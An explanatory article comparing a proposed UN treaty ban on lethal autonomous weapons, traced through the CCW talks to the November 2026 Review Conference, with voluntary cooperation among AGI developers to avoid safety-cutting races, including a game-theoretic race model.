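# Treaty bans and developer coordination: two models of cooperation on AI

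## What were the two models, and what was each meant to prevent?

Around 2015, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), campaigners and some technology executives began to warn publicly that armies might race to field weapons that choose their own targets, and that laboratories might race to build a general-purpose AI as capable as a human. They wanted states to negotiate a treaty on the weapons, and the developers of general-purpose AI to trust one another, keep up safety standards together and work for everyone's benefit.

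An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that more than a dozen nations are developing highly capable versions and that autonomous weapons have been used in some current conflicts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Definitions vary, so people who agree that AGI is dangerous may still disagree about whether a given system counts.

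In an arms race, rival states build up weapons in response to one another. In a development race, rival teams hurry to build a technology first, which puts pressure on them to cut safety work. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to work on extreme risks from technology, compared the two in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. It wrote that "arms race" is literal for weapons and a metaphor for AGI, but that competitors face a similar trap in both. A competitor who stays out loses, but everyone loses if the competition makes the world more dangerous.

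An arms race in autonomous weapons produces weapons that kill people even when they work as intended, whereas a race to develop AGI produces something that most people might welcome if it were built carefully. It therefore makes some sense to ban the weapons and to try to change how AGI developers behave.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The forum for a weapons treaty was the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted it in Geneva on 10 October 1980, and it took effect on 2 December 1983. The official UN treaty record, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, lists 128 parties. The CCW is part of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which includes the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Its preamble draws on the older principles that warring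 parties do not have an unlimited right to choose their weapons and may not use weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

The convention is a framework with general provisions on joining and on adding rules, and its prohibitions on particular weapons are in separate protocols. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols, which deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after fighting. Under Article 8, any party may propose a further protocol on a category of conventional weapon that the existing ones do not cover. A CCW ban on autonomous weapons would take this route. States accept each protocol separately. In July 2023, when 126 states belonged to the convention, 109 had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers and 97 had accepted the one on unexploded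 munitions.

States adopt a new protocol by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, explain that consensus exists when no state formally objects, and that asking for a vote counts as an objection. This is weaker than unanimity, because a government may dislike parts of a text, put its reservations on record, let the text through and then never join the treaty. But a single government that objects can stop a text that all the others support. The practice rests on Article 8 of the CCW, which does not use the word "consensus". As Disarmament Insight (2011) pointed out, Article 8 requires only that states adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and the rules of procedure for CCW conferences allow votes in some situations, such as a challenge to a ruling by the president.

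Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) blames the consensus rule for letting a few countries prevent progress on incendiary and autonomous weapons at that year's CCW conference. Ebo and Prizeman also see a benefit in the rule. Because no state risks being outvoted, militarily significant states take part, including some that doubt the need for any new rules on autonomous weapons. A ban that left those states out would not cover many of the armies most able to build the weapons. But requiring consensus slows or blocks progress. Frustration with the rule helped lead other governments to negotiate bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. In November 2026, Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" kept a CCW conference from opening treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States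 block legal rules on AI weapons*.

### The open letter of July 2015

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. On 28 July 2015, AI and robotics researchers announced an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. The idea came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, led the effort and hoped it would "help move the UN talks along", Communications of the ACM (2015) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) contains the text and the signatures, which now number more than 34,000.

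The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which is narrower than a ban on military AI or on all autonomous weapons. Meaningful human control is a proposed standard under which a person must understand, direct and answer for each use of force, so a weapon that met it would remain legal. The word "offensive" seems to leave room for defensive systems such as automatic missile interceptors, although the signatories did not say what counts as defensive. Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit preset criteria and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans make all the targeting decisions. They also wrote that AI could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, without creating new tools for killing.

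The signatories feared the spread of autonomous weapons. They acknowledged the dispute over whether robots would save soldiers' lives or make it easier to go to war, but said the key question was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. They expected the technology to be feasible within years rather than decades, and argued that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no costly, hard-to-obtain materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. The signatories warned that the weapons would sooner or later reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords. They thought the weapons ideal for assassination, for subduing a population and for killing members of a chosen ethnic group.

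In a post on catastrophic risk, the Future of Life Institute later roughly estimated the cost of killing people with small armed drones. It assumed that each drone costs $100 to make in bulk, that half of them fail, and that delivery doubles the cost, which comes to $400 per death. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, while a nuclear programme costs billions before it produces a warhead. The institute campaigns against these weapons, and its estimate relies on assumptions about near-future manufacturing and ignores any defences the target might have. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, many states that could never afford a nuclear arsenal could afford these weapons.

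The low cost of these weapons is also a problem for a ban. Evan Ackerman, in an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that Gizmodo quoted and disputed, argued that nobody would be able to prevent autonomous armed robots from existing, and that the sensible course was to make them ethical. If the parts are ordinary and inexpensive, a treaty can hardly keep them from everyone. The signatories could reply that, in their account, the black market comes after mass production by states, so a ban that stopped only states would still cut off the main supply. How much that would help depends on how well a small group could build such weapons on its own.

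The letter's argument also fit poorly with the CCW. The letter is mostly about what happens when many states build a weapon, while the CCW grew out of concern for what a weapon does to the people it hits. According to UNODA's summary, the existing protocols ban the use of certain weapons and in some cases their transfer, but not their development. Two years later, Walsh made an argument closer to humanitarian law, telling Conn (2017) in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* that the weapons armies were about to field would run on "stupid AI" that couldn't tell combatants from civilians. Better engineering might eventually remove that worry, but it would increase the worry about cheap weapons in the wrong hands.

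### The Asilomar Principles of 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered researchers and people from industry at Asilomar in California to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure. The organisers compiled existing views on how society should manage AI, condensed them into a draft list, and surveyed the participants before the meeting. Small groups then revised the list, in several cases producing competing versions of one principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. The organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

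One of them, Principle 18 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), is about weapons. It reads in full: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." This is thinner than the 2015 letter, omitting both the call for a ban and the reference to meaningful human control. It also doesn't specify who should avoid the race or how. This may be partly because a 90% threshold favours wording that few people object to.

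The principles on developers are more specific about who should act. Principle 4 calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among AI researchers and developers. Principle 5 reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Under Principle 23, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should be developed only to serve widely held ethical ideals and "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". The list never uses the term AGI. Principle 5 applies to teams working on any AI system, so reading these three principles as a plan for AGI combines things that the drafters kept under separate headings.

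They are connected, however, by an argument that Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, made in an interview for *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017). Greene said that cutting corners means putting a private good above the public good, and that racing ahead at the expense of safety is only worthwhile if the benefits of winning go disproportionately to the winner. If so, a promise to share the benefits with all humanity would make first place less valuable and weaken the temptation that Principle 5 is supposed to restrain. Rivals would have to believe the promise, which is why trust and transparency matter.

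### Treaties for one race, a research culture for the other

The Future of Life Institute discussed its principles one by one in a series of articles. Two of these, both by Ariel Conn, show that the organisers knew they were dealing with separate problems. A footnote to the first, from March 2017, restricts Principle 18 to lethal autonomous weapons and leaves the risk of companies racing to create AI for a later article on Principle 5, which followed in August.

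In March, the discussion focused on governments. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, said of the weapons race, "I assume international treaties would have to occur here." Conn added that the UN had recently agreed to begin formal discussions that would likely lead to negotiations on a ban or restrictions. Bart Selman of Cornell wanted countries to weigh the risks together, as they had with atomic and biological weapons, but also said that whether a race should be avoided is a separate question from whether it can be.

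Conn's August article starts from commercial pressure and does not involve a treaty. The first team to a breakthrough collects the money and the market power, and a company that declines to compete may not survive. Susan Craw, an AI professor, thought cooperation would be hard under such conditions and hard to police, "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle". Patrick Lin, a philosopher, treated race avoidance as part of research culture. Lin thought the culture had to come first, and that AI researchers lacked cohesion because they came from so many fields. Conn found the Partnership on AI, an industry body, encouraging, but noted that its members were mainly Western while Chinese companies were trying to catch up. Conn also asked how teams could check one another's safety work without giving away trade secrets, and left the question open.

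The division between the two models was not strict. Conn's March article opens by discussing the race to build more powerful AI together with the testing of AI in weapons, and in August the philosopher Susan Schneider worried about secretive countries as well as secretive corporations. A few interviews also do not amount to an official policy, but they are good evidence that people close to the project assumed states would handle the weapons and the profession would regulate itself.

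Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the Principles, was not satisfied with Principle 18. He told Conn in March that it "doesn't seem to have any operational form". A race needs at least two participants, so it is hard to say who is at fault. Weld expected each side to deny that it was racing, keep making its own weapons more accurate and tell the other to relax. The objection is a good one, and a treaty is one way to meet it, because a treaty can define the forbidden weapon and give each party a duty that does not depend on who started the race. Principle 5, unlike Principle 18, identifies who must act, but it has a similar gap, since two laboratories can each accuse the other of cutting corners as long as there is no agreed standard to judge them by.

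Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had signed the 2015 letter, refused to sign the Principles. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, complained that Principle 18 covers only weapons, when AI races in economics and politics could also do great damage. He thought the remaining principles were so ambiguous that the public would have to trust technology elites to interpret them well. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and workings of every advanced system. Principle 4 asks for a culture of transparency among researchers and developers, but gives them no duty to inform anyone else.

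Hibbard was unusual in backing one document and rejecting the other. Many supporters treated the two models as complementary. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, lists Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the notable signatories of the weapons letter, and GeekWire named all three as signatories of the Asilomar Principles. Walsh signed both, as did Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, co-founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), signed the letter (CSER, *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons*, 2015) and spoke at Asilomar (CSER, 2017).

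The Future of Life Institute, which hosted both texts, hoped that success with weapons would help with AGI. In the post on catastrophic risk, it called governing autonomous weapons a "dry-run" for governing AGI. The institute argued that many bodies that deal with AI leave out military matters because agreement is easier without them, and so gain no practice with the conflicts of national interest that would dominate the worst kind of AGI race. Weapons that are unpopular with the public and AI researchers looked like the easiest place to start.

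Some of the same people signed both the weapons letter and the Principles, but their signatures could do different things. People who signed the weapons letter were asking governments to act. When people who ran or worked in AI laboratories signed the Principles, they were, at least in part, making a request of themselves and their competitors.

| | Treaty model | Developer coordination |
|---|---|---|
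| Problem | An arms race in autonomous weapons, followed by their cheap and wide spread | A development race in which teams cut safety work to be first |
| Parties | States | Companies, laboratories and researchers |
| Instrument | A legally binding ban or restriction, such as a new CCW protocol | Shared principles, a common research culture and cooperation on safety standards |
| Means of enforcement | A legal duty on each state that accepts the treaty | Voluntary acceptance and pressure from peers, with no legal penalty |

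## Who had to agree to a ban on autonomous weapons, and how far have the UN talks got?

To ban autonomous weapons under the CCW, the parties must reach consensus first on starting negotiations and then on a text. By December 2026, after twelve years of talks, they had not agreed to start negotiations.

### From informal meetings to a draft

In November 2013 the parties told the chair of their annual meeting to convene informal talks among experts. Digital Watch's history of the process, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, records three rounds, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the Fifth Review Conference, a larger meeting that the parties hold about every five years, created a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every party, and diplomats do much of the talking. It works by consensus.

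The group's first substantial product was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. Under the principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Although the principles created no new legal duties, the parties found even modest texts like this hard to agree on. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an account of a session at about this time, blames the two governments for most of the difficulty. Both objected to references to human control, and Russia also objected to the idea that later work might produce a framework of rules. Reaching Critical Will campaigns for disarmament, but the two governments took similar positions in public in later years.

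Many governments gradually came to support a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Governments that value autonomy in missile defence, for example, can accept this approach, and the dispute shifts to which weapons to prohibit. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. In 2022 France, Germany and several other European states proposed a narrower ban. It would cover weapons that few commanders would want, those that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

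The expert group failed to agree on a report for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, as Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* records. The conference kept the group going and told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to United Nations (2022). Two years later the parties gave it the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" by the end of 2026. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments that disagreed about which to adopt could work on the same document. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called the wording "a carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing published by the Government of the Netherlands.

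### The rolling text of December 2025

The chair, In den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft revised after each round of talks. The group spent 30 days of formal meetings on it over three years, along with many informal consultations. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), begins by characterising a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons joined to technology that lets the whole system find, choose and attack a target while no human operator steps in.

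Two clarifications make this definition broad. A system counts even if a person sets the parameters of its targets, so a drone that an operator sends to look for tanks is an autonomous weapon if it picks out the tank and fires by itself. A system also counts even if an army can use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment.

The draft has both tiers. States may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or are otherwise impossible to use lawfully. They also may not direct autonomous weapons at civilians, or use them if the effects of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Much of this is already illegal with any weapon, but the draft goes beyond use. States are also to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from the minimum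 they need for training and countermeasures.

The regulatory tier has more practical content. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- no significant change to the mission by the system itself, including through machine learning in real time
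- a way to deactivate the weapon, or a mechanism by which it destroys or neutralises itself
- operation within a defined perimeter and against military objects

Read literally, the last item would keep the weapons from targeting people at all, which is close to what the ICRC wanted. But the whole list uses "should", so a state that ignored the list would not clearly be breaking a rule, even if the document became a treaty.

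None of this was final, and the draft opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Square brackets, which mark disputed words in diplomatic drafts, still surrounded a phrase that confined the definition to the CCW and to this set of elements. That phrase would let a government accept the definition in Geneva without accepting it anywhere else. The words "in addition to their legal obligations", which introduced the steps that states should take before deployment, were also disputed. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to delete them because they implied that legal reviews of new weapons were optional, when many states already have a duty to carry them out. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported objections that the draft did not address whether a weapon is predictable, traceable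 and reliable.

### The expert group's report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference and called the agreed elements "a monumental result". According to a machine transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations" had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone.

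The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had removed provisions on ethics and oversight from the draft agreement, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft for capturing "much of the substance" of three years of discussion. By November, the ICRC was complaining that the group had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law.

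The November complaint comes from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese newspaper report that also describes the agreed elements. The definition had narrowed to exclude cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing, so it seems to leave out many guided missiles. A prohibition on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably was dropped despite broad support. The remaining elements included a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on targets, time and area, a means of stopping the weapon where feasible, and precautions against biased data and against people trusting the machine too much. Governments also repeated that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

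### Which governments wanted a treaty?

More governments support a treaty on autonomous weapons than have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Midway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Its worldwide count is 130, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, and the campaign's director put the opponents at about a dozen. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 governments that were ready to negotiate on the text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). WILPF reported that the number rose from just over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined.

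The campaign has an interest in reporting large numbers, but a public vote in New York also showed wide support. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported 163 votes in favour, nine abstentions and five votes against, from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. A year earlier, 156 states had supported a milder resolution that asked the CCW only to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The 2026 resolution is not binding, and an "instrument" need not be a treaty, so a government could vote for it and still prefer voluntary guidelines.

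Russia's delegate told the September meeting that the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions", and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. The United States was willing to produce a document as long as it was voluntary. In a paper of 4 November it proposed five more years of work, with a first version of non-binding guidance by the end of 2029. Israel voted against the October resolution. It also resisted a timetable for a binding agreement, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

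China abstained in October. In September its delegate had supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. China has long been willing to ban some autonomous weapons, but its 2022 working paper defined the "unacceptable" ones narrowly. To qualify, a weapon would have to be impossible to switch off once it was running, among other things. A ban on those terms would cover few of the weapons an army might buy. India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, when it considered a binding instrument premature and wanted the CCW to keep the issue. India was not among the five opponents in 2026.

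The European powers were divided. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, France and Germany were among some 50 states that called on 22 October for a strict mandate to negotiate. Britain, which has argued in the past that existing international law is enough, did not join them. It told the September meeting that the next mandate should "command broad support". The British public may be keener on a treaty. A survey for the Future of Life Institute found that 94% of British respondents favoured one to control AI weapons, though "control" is easy to agree with and the institute campaigns for such a treaty.

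### The case against new law, and the replies

Opponents first argue that the law already covers these weapons. Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that there were no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions. The United States maintained in its November paper that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. On this view, the law already forbids an army to use an autonomous weapon if doing so would hit civilians indiscriminately, so a treaty would add nothing.

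Supporters of a treaty agree that the existing law applies, but they doubt that it settles enough. The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants does not specify how long a weapon may search on its own, how large an area it may cover, or how unpredictable it may be. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" if governments answer such questions separately. The expert group's history supports this point, since governments that all accepted the existing law spent years disagreeing over what it required of autonomous weapons. But a treaty would not necessarily settle those disagreements, because the governments negotiating it would bring the same views.

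Another argument against a ban is that autonomous weapons might spare civilians. Russia spoke of "big advantages" in reducing harm, and the United States argued that armies could lower the risk to civilians by using autonomous functions properly. A broad ban might delay a weapon that identifies rocket launchers more reliably than a tired soldier does. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, rejected this reasoning when the targets are people. Hinds called leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm an ethical problem that better technology cannot fix.

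The two sides are partly arguing about different targets. Hinds objects to machines that select human beings, while the strongest examples of precision involve strikes on launchers, radars and vehicles, which the two-tier approach would regulate rather than prohibit. A government could accept the argument about precision and still support a ban on targeting people. Evidence from current wars does not settle the matter either. NPR cited a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but people controlled those drones remotely, so the figure is better evidence about cheap drones than about autonomy.

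Governments also worry that their rivals would cheat or never sign. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that all the relevant states had to take part, including those with the most advanced technology. North Korea and Russia had voted against the October resolution and China had abstained. After the conference, 日本時事新聞 wrote that a protocol without them would restrict Japan but not these neighbours.

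This is a serious worry, and supporters can't remove it by pointing to their majority, but they have some answers. A rival that would break a treaty would ignore voluntary guidelines just as readily, so the worry is no reason to prefer the American alternative. A two-tier treaty would also leave its members many autonomous weapons, including defensive ones, so they would be at less of a disadvantage if they complied and a rival cheated. And if governments wait until every rival is willing, the least willing of them decides when the rules begin. It is harder to say how anyone would detect cheating, and that problem affects a protocol and voluntary guidelines alike.

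The remaining arguments concern timing. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate, because governments still disagreed about which weapons were at issue and what the problem was. The expert group's agreed definition has weakened that objection. By 2026 the United States put more weight on flexibility, since governments can revise guidelines as technology and military practice change, and can apply them without waiting for ratification. But under the American timetable the first guidelines might not have appeared until the end of 2029, later than the draft treaties that other governments were proposing. Seven of those governments replied that the open questions should be dealt with in a negotiation, and that discussing them again beforehand would not help.

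### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a plan for a draft protocol within a year, described by Løvold (2026) in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed allowing two years. Both proposals went to the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

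| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

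The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure for the 2026 conference, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. The CCW has long allowed observers such as the European Union to speak, but diplomats expected Russia to object, as Løvold (2026) reported on the eve of the meeting in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes the dispute over observers' rights that disrupted the opening day. In November 2024, Russia had also refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the parties restricted observers, and that year's meeting was held informally, according to Varella (2024) in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The 2025 annual meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, Reaching Critical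 Will noted.

According to Løvold's account of the final days, Schialer's proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening its key parts were all in square brackets. A delegation had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Under another passage, the new agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

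On Friday afternoon a proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared. Nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. Delegates heard that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Overnight the majority made repeated concessions, changing the "framework protocol" to a plain "protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then dropping that presumption.

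At about two in the morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer committed anyone to a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference ended shortly before five on Saturday 21 November.

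日本時事新聞's description of the adopted final document is consistent with this account. The decision does not use the word "negotiate". The expert group must elaborate an instrument by consensus, without prejudging the instrument's nature. The instrument must specify how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put that law into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its report to the 2028 annual meeting, it will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

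The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the annual meeting on 10–12 November. The parties also endorsed the September elements and added one full-time post to the convention's small support staff. The final document does not name the governments that objected to stronger wording, so the public depends on reporters with sources in the room to identify them. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) and a Guardian report, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), also attribute the outcome to Russian objections.

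### How a majority ended up with a weaker text

The expert group's mandate was about to expire, and without a new one the CCW would have had no body working on autonomous weapons. Governments that wanted a treaty had more to lose from that than governments that did not, so Russia could wait. Each time the talks stalled, the majority had a reason to make concessions, and the text moved toward Russia's position.

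The consensus rule also allowed any treaty supporter to veto the weak mandate and leave the conference with nothing. Stop Killer Robots had urged governments to do this, calling a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject", but none did. A veto is only useful to a government that prefers failure to the deal on offer, and that night only the reluctant governments did.

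Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, at least 65, can require a conference on a new protocol, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out to governments before the meeting. Sixty-six parties had already declared that they were ready to negotiate. But under current practice the conference would still adopt its protocol by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block the finished text even if they couldn't block the talks. Supporters might gain only a public negotiation over a draft.

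They could also have left the CCW years ago, as other governments did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. They stayed mainly to keep the military powers in the talks. In the CCW, Russia, the United States, Israel and China had at least endorsed a definition, a responsible human chain of command and the principle that machines cannot bear responsibility. In den Bosch told the September meeting that the convention let states with different security outlooks and technical abilities deal with one another directly.

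Russia also praised the CCW as the best forum and called discussion elsewhere "counterproductive". It can block any decision there, which gives it an obvious reason to prefer that forum. Having the military powers in the talks is most useful to supporters if those countries might eventually change their position. Otherwise, the arrangement mainly protects those countries, because a majority that keeps hoping for their consent is less likely to write its own treaty.

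### Progress or failure?

Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament could still function. That view has some merit, because the expert group must now write a document, while its 2023 mandate only allowed it to collect elements for one. The group has two years instead of three, and its agenda explicitly includes the question of a binding protocol. The ICRC was disappointed but thought that the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal.

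Campaigners called the result a "nothing burger". The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute predicted years of discussion "with no meaningful solution in sight". These criticisms are well grounded in the mandate, which gives the group 20 days of meetings in all, fewer than either treaty proposal would have provided. The group must adopt its 2028 report by consensus, so any government that opposes a binding protocol can block a recommendation for one. The parties had already told the same group to "elaborate" measures in 2021, so that verb in the mandate is not new.

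The parties postponed deciding whether the rules will be legally binding, the question that divided the conference, and the same governments can still block that decision. Whether people call the outcome progress or failure depends mostly on whether they compare it with a collapse of the talks or with the treaty mandate that a majority had supported a few days earlier. The attempt to start treaty negotiations is better described as a failure, although the technical work on a text did move forward.

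Belgium had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, and Løvold concluded that serious governments would now have to look outside it. The new mandate does not stop them from doing so before 2028. They would have to decide whether a treaty without the main military powers is worth more than continued talks with them in Geneva.

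## Why would rival AGI developers cooperate at all?

The governments in Geneva had a convention under which to discuss their disagreements. Rival AGI developers had nothing comparable, and a company that slowed down to test its system could not be sure that its competitors would do the same. In 2017, Conn quoted Elon Musk's description of this fear: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." The most developed explanations of why a company in that position would voluntarily hold back come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

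### How a rival's enmity makes the leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

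A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e), because the leader's AI is safe with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the loser. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

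s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. If it chose a higher level of safety, the second team would undercut it, and the leader would reduce its own precautions in response, until its safety level fell to Δ/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

For example, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4, on a scale where dropping all precautions is worth 1. With e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With e = 0.5, it chooses s = 0.8 and the chance is 20%. In the second case, the other team could overtake by cutting its safety to 0.4, for an expected payoff of 0.4. It can expect the same payoff by doing nothing (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), so it has no reason to try. If e fell to 0.4, the leader could take every precaution.

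The technology and the size of the lead are the same in all these cases, and only the loser's attitude to losing changes. The formula therefore supports the argument, suggested by Joshua Greene's remarks, that a promise to share the benefits of AGI would make the race safer. How safely the leader works depends on the enmity of the team in second place, so the leader's promise does little good if its own staff and admirers trust it but that team does not.

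### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking. When μ is close to zero, a team can gain so much by skipping precautions that no team takes any.

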